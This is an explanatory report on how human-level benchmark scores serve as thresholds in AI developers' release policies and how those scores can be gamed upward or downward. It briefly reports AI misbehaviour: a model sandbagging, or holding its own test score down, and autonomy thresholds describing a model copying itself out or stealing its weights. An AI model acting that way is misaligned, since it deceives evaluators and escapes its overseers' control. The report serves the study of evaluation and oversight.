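# Human-level benchmark scores as thresholds in AI release policies, and whether they can be gamed

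## Human baselines, release policies and what gaming a threshold means

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) measure their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 200 chemistry questions with one right answer each. They often compare a model's score with a human baseline, which is the score that a stated group of people obtained, or would probably obtain, on the same benchmark. These comparisons appear in product announcements and also bear on release policies, the rules a developer publishes about what it must test or put in place before it releases a model. The most comprehensive release policies are frontier safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which the developer must do more testing, strengthen its safeguards or halt.

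Gaming a threshold means moving a model's score across it, or keeping the score from crossing it, without changing the model's ability. Thresholds based on human-level scores can be gamed in many ways, partly because the term "human-level" leaves much unspecified.

### What "human-level" leaves open

A benchmark score depends on the questions as well as on the system. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, explains the point with mazes. Call the system π and a single maze μ, and write ψ(π, μ) for the result one would expect from the system on that maze, averaged over repeated tries. The usual benchmark score is then the average over the n mazes in the set:

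S(π) = (1/n) · [ψ(π, μ₁) + … + ψ(π, μₙ)]

If the tester replaces the large mazes with small ones, the score S rises, though the system navigates no better than before. Burden contrasts this score with a capability, such as the largest maze the system can reliably solve, which should stay the same whatever mix of mazes the tester picks.

A human baseline partly solves the problem. A score of 75% means little by itself, but it is more informative if the reader knows that trained chemists score 60% on the same questions. The comparison is useful only if the reader also knows who took the test, under what conditions, and whether the 60% is their average, their best score or something else.

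A human baseline depends heavily on which people are tested. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, put the average score of subject specialists on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at about 70%, compared with 85 to 88% for leading models. A sample of ordinary adults would presumably have set a far lower baseline. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, call for a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That is a sensible baseline for general intelligence but a poor one for virology.

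Benchmarks can measure their human baselines under very different conditions. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests skill in designing experiments, paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts had an AI model to write their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, two people attempted each task within a soft limit of four hours, and they could use a programming assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Its human baseline is therefore the score of a person working with a strong model, whereas the *TasteVal* baseline is closer to an expert's own judgement.

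A human baseline also depends on how individual results are combined. The *TasteVal* baseline uses the best human attempt on each task, so it may be higher than any one person's score if different people did best on different tasks. An average can instead set the baseline well below what a good expert would score. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a small study by the company Mercor, in which 12 junior accountants attempted simplified tasks from Mercor's own accounting benchmark. Their average accuracy was about 37%, with a range from 0% to about 90%. A model that scored 40% would have been "above human level" by that average but far behind a good accountant. Burnell and colleagues avoid a single baseline by reporting what share of the human sample a system outscores, which distinguishes a system at the median from one at the 99th percentile.

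Researchers have complained about loose comparisons with human performance for years. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argued that claims of superhuman skill on language tests lacked adequate grounds. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks for human baselines only if a benchmark's makers report human performance and explain how they obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that developers' safety reports may claim a score "above human average" without saying which humans.

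These details matter to forecasters, who often predict when a model will pass a human baseline. In Barton's study, OpenAI's o3 passed the average accountant in spring 2025. The later GPT-5 reached about 69%, well short of the best accountant, and recent models score at or near 100%. The crossing date therefore depends on whether the baseline is the average accountant or the best one, and a forecaster could be right about one date and wrong about the other. Models can also reach a baseline quickly. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* recounts that they reached human level on GPQA within a year of its release in 2023. When a forecast depends on a few points of score, a developer can change the date by gaining those points through test-taking technique as well as by building a better model.

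### The same line as milestone and as safety trigger

Developers use human comparisons for two purposes, and their interests differ between them. One purpose is to mark a milestone, in support of a claim of progress. OpenAI's release page for GPT-5.4 reported a score of 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer by screenshot, keyboard and mouse, against a human score of 72.4%. The company described this 2.6-point lead as "surpassing human performance". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page of September 2026, opens with several benchmarks on which the new model scores at or near the maximum. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports the boldest claim of this kind, OpenAI's statement that Astra probably marks the onset of artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A developer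 that crosses such a line gains customers, investors and prestige.

When a comparison with humans is used as a safety trigger, it creates duties for the developer. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. When a model comes near a threshold, these policies require tighter protection against theft of the model and tighter limits on its use. Most of the policies also give conditions for stopping deployment. The thresholds are mostly written in words rather than as scores, and test scores, with or without a human comparison, serve as evidence of whether a model has reached them.

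The duties cost money and delay releases, so here the developer gains by staying below the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the launch, placed the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a first for the company, and said that this required stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had already put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) conceded that the company's safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

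Developers have an incentive to raise a model's score when the threshold is a milestone and to lower it when the threshold triggers safety measures. Suppose that trained novices score 60% on a biology benchmark, and that a model scores 57% when it answers each question once and 63% when it answers each question ten times and submits its most common answer. Both scores are accurate, but a developer with a product to sell has reason to publish 63% and say that the model beats trained people. If a score of 60% would trigger two months of extra testing, the same developer has reason to report 57%.

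A developer can game a benchmark score downward without tampering, by giving the model few tools, stopping after one attempt, or testing a version that already refuses dangerous requests. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the last practice makes a model look less dangerous than it may be once users get around the refusals. They cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning from another industry where the manufacturer wanted a low reading.

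None of this shows that any AI developer has deliberately held down a safety score. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues treated selective reporting of safety tests partly as a future concern. The incentive to keep scores low is also more mixed than the biology example suggests, because a high danger rating can help sell a model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model that OpenAI built to find and exploit security flaws and offers to vetted security professionals. The rating is presumably part of the model's appeal to those buyers.

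A false positive occurs when a model meets a threshold without the ability that the threshold stands for, and a false negative occurs when a model has the ability but doesn't meet the threshold. Upward gaming produces false positives and downward gaming produces false negatives, but both also occur in honest testing. A false positive on a milestone misleads buyers and forecasters, while one on a safety trigger wastes effort on unneeded safeguards. A false negative on a safety trigger is the dangerous error, because a capable model is then released without the protection that the developer's policy requires.

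Some safety tests accept many false positives to avoid that outcome. In a worked example from McCaslin and colleagues, novices with a science degree score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, since the test is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or higher is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer must test further. Such a rule-out test fails if the low score comes from half-hearted elicitation, which is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or repeated tries.

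### Ways to move a score

Most of the techniques that raise a score have a counterpart in the school examination hall.

Ensembling combines the answers of several models, or of several runs of one model, into one answer. Similarly, if five pupils take the same mathematics test and submit the answer most of them reached for each question, their joint score may be higher than any of their individual scores, even though none of them has learned any mathematics.

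A harness is the software around a model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and retries during a test. It is like giving a pupil a calculator, a formula sheet and permission to try again. Burnell and colleagues observe that if we count the harness as part of the system, we seem to be saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

Tuning means adjusting a model's training, prompts or settings to raise its score on a particular benchmark, much as a pupil might drill the one essay format that the examiner likes. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, but it gives the model the same advantage as if it were deliberate.

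Test-set adaptation, the least obvious, is any use of the test questions, or of repeated scores on them, to choose or change the system. For example, a pupil who can resit the same multiple-choice paper and sees only his total mark can change one answer at a time and keep each change that raises the total. If the paper has 40 questions with four options each, he can get a perfect score within 120 resits without reading a question.

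Whether any of this counts as gaming depends on what the score is used to claim. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared include an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their abilities. A proper test for a safety trigger therefore includes repeated attempts and a good harness, because a determined criminal would use them too. The same methods mislead when a developer compares the result with the scores of people who worked alone and answered once, but does not disclose the difference.

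### Three questions for a real gain

Underlying ability means performance that carries over to new tasks of the same kind, at the same budget, and to the work that the benchmark represents. Any rise in a score can therefore be tested by checking whether it holds on new questions, at an equal budget, and on the real task. Later sections apply this test to the evidence on ensembles, tuning and real work.

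New questions expose contamination and most test-set adaptation. Suppose an older model scores 60% on a published benchmark and its successor scores 75%, but on a fresh set that neither the developer nor the models have seen, they score 58% and 63%. The gain has shrunk from 15 points to 5. The older model has to be tested on the fresh set too, because otherwise a drop in the newer model's score could mean either that its gain was inflated or that the new questions were harder. Burnell and colleagues call for private questions for this reason. They also call for independent checks and a variety of formats, so that skill at one kind of question is not mistaken for general skill.

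Budget means attempts, computing, time and tools. If the successor reached 75% by voting over 64 runs and the older model had one run, the older model should get 64 runs too. If it then reaches 73%, only two points of the gain come from the new model, and the rest come from the extra runs. Burnell and colleagues argue that evaluators should test the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people will use. That is the right way to measure what a system can do, which is what matters for a safety trigger. But a claim that the *model* has improved still requires a comparison at equal budgets.

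Equal budgets are harder to define when comparing a model with people. In Barton's study, Claude Opus 5 finished every attempt in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 and 180 minutes. A developer could run the model several times and still use less time than one accountant. Allowing equal time, equal money or equal attempts would therefore give three different comparisons, and anyone claiming human-level performance ought to say in which of them the model matched or beat people.

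The move to the real task is the most demanding of the three. Burden argues that people evaluate systems to predict how they will perform outside the test, and a benchmark can fail at this even when every question is new and every budget is equal. Burnell and colleagues say that their own cognitive tests cannot replace trials on the actual workflow. Barton similarly limits his conclusion to clearly defined accounting tasks of medium length, and he starts from the puzzle that rapidly rising scores have so far had little visible effect on American productivity statistics.

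When a benchmark score is used as a safety trigger, an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability has to ask whether a low score stays low on different questions, with a budget as large as a serious attacker's, and when a person with some training works with the model on the task itself.

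## Policies that write a score or a human comparison into the threshold

A release policy can define its threshold by comparison with people, so that the developer takes on some duty once a model matches a stated group. Few policies put a number on this comparison. More often the developer describes it in words, leaves the number blank, or sets a number for something other than the model's ability.

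### GPT-2 and the New York Times

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages while the company and outside researchers studied how people might misuse it. A version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) came out in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. With the August release, OpenAI published a follow-up report that cited an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

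According to a footnote, a person generated the GPT-2 samples and periodically picked some to show to readers, to imitate a modern disinformation operation. This is a fair way to study misuse, since a propagandist would also throw away bad drafts, but the 72% score probably overstates how convincing GPT-2 was without a human editor.

OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, yet it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same August announcement. The report gives no credibility score that would have led OpenAI to hold the model back. OpenAI also considered other facts, such as that more than five groups had already replicated GPT-2. Software for detecting machine-written text was only accurate in the low to mid 90s percent, while OpenAI thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9%. The company planned to release the largest version,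 with 1,558 million parameters, a few months later, unless misuse of the 774-million version or findings from OpenAI's partners changed its mind.

Someone could have read an 11-point gap between GPT-2 and the New York Times as a reason to withhold the model, because it was already dangerously close to professional journalism, or as a reason to release it, because it still fell short. A threshold set beforehand would have determined which interpretation applied.

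### OpenAI's persuasion levels

Four years later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set such thresholds in advance, though in words. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The persuasion levels were a ladder of human comparisons:

| Level | What the model's content can match or do |
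|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, but a model can produce persuasive content up to its own skill level at almost no cost. A model at the medium level would be like a very large, cheap workforce of moderately skilled writers.

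The levels for model autonomy depended on which tasks a model could do rather than on whether it matched people. A model rated medium could acquire resources and chain actions together, for example by completing a job on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. One rated high could carry out new, open-ended machine-learning work on a real codebase. One rated critical could survive and copy itself outside the company, steal its own weights despite current security, or do AI research without human help.

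OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. In the framework's hypothetical example, the preparedness team reports that a newly trained model poses a high persuasion risk, and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, accepts the evidence. OpenAI then may not deploy the model until safeguards bring the rating down to medium, and it must protect the model from likely theft by foreign disinformation groups. Leadership makes the final decision, which the board can overrule, and an outside audit confirms the lower rating before release.

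Because the deployment rule counted the rating after safeguards, a model could keep its full persuasive ability and still qualify for deployment. This makes sense if the safeguards are robust. But if the safeguard trains the model to refuse political requests and the test consists of political articles, the score would fall steeply even though the model could still argue persuasively about anything else.

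OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework contained no human scores. Its sample scorecard used placeholders, such as a model performing below the human baseline by "X% vs Y%". OpenAI called its own levels speculative. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the document but found it very vague in places, and warned that it depended on the company honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics.

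OpenAI registered its persuasion thresholds for GPT-4o before the experiment, which stops a developer from choosing a threshold after seeing the result. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares the model's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve cases. OpenAI rated its text as having "marginally crossed into medium risk" but its voice as low risk. Among more than 3,800 survey participants, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips did, and conversations with it shifted opinion 65% as much as conversations with a person.

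A model's overall risk rating was its highest rating in any category, so this marginal result on persuasion made GPT-4o a medium-risk model. The rating did not affect the release, because the rules allowed OpenAI to deploy low- and medium-risk models.

### The percentile that rated o1

OpenAI later moved to a percentile. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* describes the test and gives the results for three models: GPT-4o, o3-mini and o1, the company's first full-scale reasoning model. The testers took posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. They collected persuasive human replies and had the models write replies to the same kind of post. Human evaluators then graded each reply from 1 to 5, in 3,000 evaluations. If M is the grade of a randomly chosen model reply and H the grade of a randomly chosen human reply, the score is:

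percentile = P(M > H)

All three models scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI wrote that clear superhuman performance would be well above the 95th percentile, and it rated o3-mini medium risk for persuasion because the model matched human writers but did not outperform the best of them. OpenAI also rated o1 medium risk overall.

This is the closest that OpenAI came to a numerical human threshold, but the number doesn't match the policy well. The 2023 framework defines its high level by comparison to a person who can shift opinion across a country. Beating 95% of Reddit replies is a different achievement, and the framework gives no way to convert one into the other. The evaluators also graded how persuasive a reply seemed to them, whereas the policy was about changing what people believe or do.

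The result depends heavily on which human replies are used. Replies by ordinary adults with no interest in arguing would presumably have been easier to beat and might have pushed o1 past the 95th percentile. o1 would probably have ranked lower against professional speechwriters. A developer could therefore move a model across the threshold by changing the comparison group, without changing the model.

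An average percentile can also hide a model's best work. Suppose every reply by one model beats 85% of human replies, while half of a second model's replies beat every human reply and the other half beat 70% of them. Both models score 85%, but the second is much more useful to a propagandist, who can generate ten replies and post the best, as the human editor did with GPT-2.

### Why persuasion left the framework

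OpenAI dropped the persuasion threshold in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of ability that the company tracks, which are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A second list covers abilities that need more research before the company can set thresholds for them. Persuasion is on neither list. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop testing for persuasion and manipulation risks before release.

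The new framework tracks a category only if its harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion looks weakest on the last two criteria because propaganda is old and its effects usually build up slowly enough for governments and platforms to respond. But these criteria could exclude any harm that spreads gradually, however large it becomes.

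Reactions were mixed. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, called the removal the one big change that was definitely not okay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said on X that he was glad of the update overall, as Fortune (2025) reported, but he objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

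The removal matters here because persuasion was the category in which OpenAI most directly compared its models with people. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework later included a harmful manipulation threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, but that threshold contains no human benchmark.

### Magic and xAI

METR's comparison of twelve policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, singles out Magic and xAI for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

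Magic, which develops coding models, uses a score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench to trigger further evaluations. It has also committed to building detailed tests for dangerous abilities before it deploys frontier coding models. It describes the dangers themselves in words, sometimes with figures. Its cyberattack threshold includes cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding new security flaws to a tenth. It also includes giving a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. These figures describe uplift, or how much better people do a task with the model than without it, and no benchmark score corresponds to them directly.

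xAI has two numerical limits on deployment. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal benchmark of biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model states when asked neutrally with what it states under pressure to lie.

Both limits concern how the model behaves, and neither is a human score, so a highly capable model can pass by refusing to answer and a weak one can fail by willingly giving bad answers. The protection from the first limit also depends on the number of attempts. If a user asked a question in 20 different ways, with an independent 5% chance of an answer each time, the chance of at least one answer would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, but a limit on single answers still protects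 less than it seems to.

xAI does make a human comparison for cyberattacks, in words. It cites outside assessments that its models remain below the abilities of a human professional and relies on its basic refusal policy for that reason. A model that reached professional level would therefore remove the stated justification for light safeguards. The company has promised to keep reassessing the risk, but it has not fixed the test, the professional or the score that would change its approach.

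### METR's template, step by step

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* has the most complete scheme for turning human scores into triggers. It is a draft policy meant as a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones and who want cheap tests to show that their models pose no catastrophic risk.

The developer treats its models as safe to build and release only while they score below a general capability threshold on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They must also score below "pre-hazard" thresholds on tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and the developer must not have given them special training on chemical or biological data.

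The general threshold is set relative to other AI models, somewhat below the best scores of early 2024. For the pre-hazard thresholds, METR recommends a level "significantly below human expert performance" and gives reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, a human expert scores 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. On BioLP-Bench, which also tests knowledge of laboratory protocols, the average expert scores 38.4%, o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%. For cyberattacks and AI research, METR lists only model scores.

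The thresholds are blank, and each developer fills in its own. If a developer chose 50% for ProtocolQA, GPT-4o would exceed the threshold despite scoring more than 20 points below an expert. METR accepts such false positives because simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities, and because the first consequence of crossing a threshold is more testing. A model must stay below every threshold, so a developer can't offset a high score in biology with a low one in programming.

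Developers have more freedom in how they score the model. METR permits consensus@k, in which the model answers each question k times and its most common answer is submitted, "where appropriate". The ProtocolQA scores for o1-preview and GPT-4o use 32 answers per question, while the BioLP-Bench scores for o1 and GPT-4o use one. The template doesn't specify k or which benchmarks should use consensus, so a developer whose model crosses the threshold only with consensus scoring could decide that consensus was inappropriate.

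The developer must also predict when its models will cross each threshold. It fits scaling laws, formulas that relate the computing used in training to the score, and uses them to estimate how much computing a model would need to reach each one. Staff give these forecasts to the chief executive and the rest of the organisation, and consult an outside auditor about the estimates every three to six months.

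The forecasts also depend on the scoring method. If the threshold is 55% and a model scores 40% with single answers, gaining 5 points each time the developer doubles its training computing, it will cross after three doublings, at 8 times the present computing. If consensus consistently adds 6 points, the model starts at 46% and crosses after two doublings, at 4 times. A developer that doubles its computing every year and forecasts from single-answer scores would therefore predict the consensus crossing a year too late.

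When a model reaches a threshold, the responsible team tells the chief executive, the auditor and the whole organisation, and a stricter set of rules takes effect immediately:

1. The developer looks for tasks that a dangerous model would have to be able to do and tests whether its own model can do them. The effort must match that of a malicious actor with full access, including extra training, better tools and several copies of the model working together.
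2. It reports which abilities it can rule out. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the report and make the final determination.
3. If it can't rule out an ability, it puts the required safeguards in place or halts development and deployment until it can.
4. It repeats the process at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times as much effective computing as the last one it tested.

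The developer must also halt further frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities.

METR suggests a second use of human scores at this stage. Developers would publish early warning thresholds, the scores below which they feel confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a private benchmark is still in development, they may define the threshold by human experts' performance, or by how much the model improves human performance. Reaching the threshold would then lead to a fuller investigation of whether the danger is real.

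The template still lets a developer change the benchmarks or the threshold scores, provided that a committee approves the change two weeks beforehand and the developer publishes it. The public record offers some protection, but it doesn't stop a developer from raising a threshold just before its next model would reach it.

### Human comparisons in words

Most large developers compare their models with people in words and attach no score. The thresholds for AI research are the clearest examples. METR's comparison, in its December 2025 edition, quotes the following:

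| Developer | Level | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI R&D-4 | Can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company |
| OpenAI | AI Self-improvement, High | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | ML R&D automation level 1 | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost |
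| Microsoft | Advanced Autonomy, High | Can do general tasks worth several days of human labour, or the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of expert humans |
| Amazon | Automated AI R&D | Can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models |

Meta has no separate threshold for AI research and treats it as something that could increase other abilities. Its cyberattack thresholds are based on human effort. To meet one of them, a model must automatically and cheaply find and exploit flaws in current, well-protected software that a team of human experts would take a month or more to find.

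These comparisons set very different standards. An entry-level researcher is a much lower bar than any team at Google, and people could disagree about who counts as "mid-career". The thresholds for biological weapons mostly compare what people can do with and without the model. Anthropic's threshold covers significant help to someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI's covers help to a novice beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. Neither requires the model to match a human expert on a test, though a developer may use such a match as evidence.

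The details of these policies go out of date quickly. METR's table of policies lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced with version 3.0. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too. When OpenAI placed its model Astra at the critical level for cybersecurity in September, it still relied on a description. The company wrote that, given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new security flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them, with no human directing the process.

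OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, reserved the critical level for models that could exploit flaws "across all software projects", whereas the 2025 version requires this only "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model can meet the newer wording more easily, which makes it stricter on the company. A developer could just as easily loosen a threshold by changing a few words, and this might attract less attention than raising a numerical threshold from 50% to 70%.

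Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds provide flexibility while the science of testing is immature. This is a strong argument because models often outgrow a benchmark soon after a policy adopts it. Qualitative thresholds also cover dangers that a fixed set of questions misses. However, someone has to decide whether the evidence meets the description, and that person usually works for the developer. Instead of gaming a score, as it could under a numerical threshold, the developer can interpret the score more leniently. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

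OpenAI's 2025 framework also covers the possibility that the model itself might hold its score down, which the company calls sandbagging. OpenAI proposes either finding a way of testing that overcomes this or assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model could have scored.

### What European and Californian rules require

Regulators have largely let developers choose whether to state thresholds as numbers or in words. Measure 4.1 of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the European Union's AI Act, requires developers that sign the code to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be based on what a model can do, though they may also account for its tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached.

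A threshold such as "above the average expert on ProtocolQA" would be clearly measurable, but "able to automate the work of an entry-level researcher" may not be unless the developer also specifies the tests. If the policy also requires a tier that no model has reached, a human score on a benchmark stops qualifying once a model passes it. The developer must then find a harder test or a group of people who score higher.

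California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the thresholds don't have to be numerical. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It lists "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as one route to such harm, but doesn't specify a test for comparing a model with human experts.

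But the developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. This obligation gives a numerical threshold more weight, because an outsider can more easily check whether a model scored above 50% than whether it could replace a junior researcher. It may also give cautious lawyers a reason to advise against numerical thresholds.

### No pledge on general human-level ability

The thresholds in METR's comparison are based on particular dangers, such as a biological attack or runaway AI research. A general human-level score alone is not a reason to withhold or release a model under any of them. A model could match people across a broad set of benchmarks without triggering any threshold, if its developer judged it to be below each one.

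Microsoft's level for advanced autonomy comes closest to a human-level release threshold, because it covers general tasks equivalent to several days of human labour. But Microsoft attaches no benchmark score to the level, and uses it to guide decisions about safeguards and deployment. METR's template has a general threshold, but it compares a model with other AI models rather than with people, and crossing it leads to further testing.

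Milestones and safety triggers therefore remain largely separate. OpenAI presented Astra as the probable start of artificial general intelligence, but its 2025 framework has no category for general ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed common standards that could fill this gap by limiting how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, measured mainly by how well a model predicts text. The proposal is addressed to the industry, and OpenAI has left open how anyone would enforce it.

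## Release decisions that used human baselines as evidence

A threshold defined as meaningful help to a novice doesn't specify a test score, so the developer has to choose tests and argue from the results that its model has or hasn't reached the threshold. It sets out this argument in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. From 2024, many system cards compared models with trained scientists, and the models soon matched the scientists on many of the tests.

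### What a failed test can rule out

Developers mostly used the scientists' scores in rule-out tests, where only a low score by the model is strong evidence. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a blog post about tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Luca Righetti (2024) judged each test by whether it is clearly easier than causing the real harm and whether the model clearly fails it. A score supports release only if both are true.

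Some invented numbers show why failing such a test tells us more than passing it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A model with that ability would pass the test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the ability is then:

- if it fails: (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 2%
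- if it passes: (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 32%

A fail nearly rules the ability out, while a pass leaves the developer only somewhat more worried than before.

A fail is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if the developer put little effort into testing it. If a dangerous model would pass only 60% of the time because it had no tools and a single attempt, a fail still leaves a 17% chance that the model is dangerous. A pass is no evidence of danger once harmless models pass as often as dangerous ones. Evaluators call a test saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones.

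An expert's score is a convenient threshold. If a model scores lower on questions about a procedure than the people who perform it for a living, it probably can't coach a beginner through it. A model that scores higher may still be unable to, because a beginner needs more than correct answers to exam questions.

### o1-preview and three multiple-choice tests

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and rated it medium for weapons risk. A high rating would have stopped the release until safeguards brought the risk down. The company argued that making such a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skill that the model could not replace. Its laboratory study wasn't finished, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests as stand-ins. Righetti set the results beside the human scores he could find:

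| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview, near-final version | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 57% | 74.5% | About 79%, using Google |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% | OpenAI gave no figure |
| Cloning scenarios (planning multi-step experiments) | 39.4% | 39.4% | 60%, using specialist software |

OpenAI added that the final model scored 81% on ProtocolQA. The released model therefore did about as well as the experts, or slightly better, on a test that OpenAI cited as a sign of the model's limits. OpenAI's card didn't mention the experts' score, which came from the benchmark's makers.

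The second test had no human baseline. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) later gave two for what appears to be the same set of questions. A PhD scientist at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the experts' most common answers combined scored 80%. Even GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated low, passed the individual scientist's mark, but o1-preview was 11 points short of the combined one. Using a consensus baseline, which is ensembling applied to people, raised the pass mark by 17 points.

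Only the cloning test showed a clear gap, with o1-preview about halfway between random guessing (20%) and the experts. But the model had to solve each problem in one go and without the software. Righetti wondered whether a novice working through the steps with the model could beat 60%. He had some reason to, since novices had scored 20 to 30% on an earlier set of long biology questions with the internet alone and 50 to 70% with GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o on its own may have scored close to zero. But when the US AI Safety Institute gave models extra tools on the cloning test, it found no clear effect.

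Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and added, "I don't know if OpenAI can tell either." He also credited the company with publishing enough for an outsider to check. The tests did not agree very well. The maker of BioLP-Bench commented under the post that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 48% and 53% on ProtocolQA but 7.1% and 17% on his benchmark. The two models scored similarly on one troubleshooting test but differed by more than a factor of two on the other, so a developer's choice of test can determine whether its model clearly fails.

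### A harder ProtocolQA and the first "High" rating

OpenAI then made ProtocolQA harder by removing the options from 108 of the multiple-choice questions and asking for short written answers, which it considered more realistic. It also recruited 19 PhD scientists to set a baseline. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score 54%, far below the 79% on the multiple-choice version. Models' scores fell further than the scientists' did. A version of o3 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse questions scored 43% with web browsing, and when the company removed more contaminated results, the score dropped below the scientists' median.

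A developer could therefore report that its best model matched experts or trailed them, depending on the format. The open-ended version is the better test of whether someone can fix a failed experiment, since real troubleshooting isn't multiple choice. But changing to it also meant that OpenAI again had a test its models failed, which it could use to rule out the capability.

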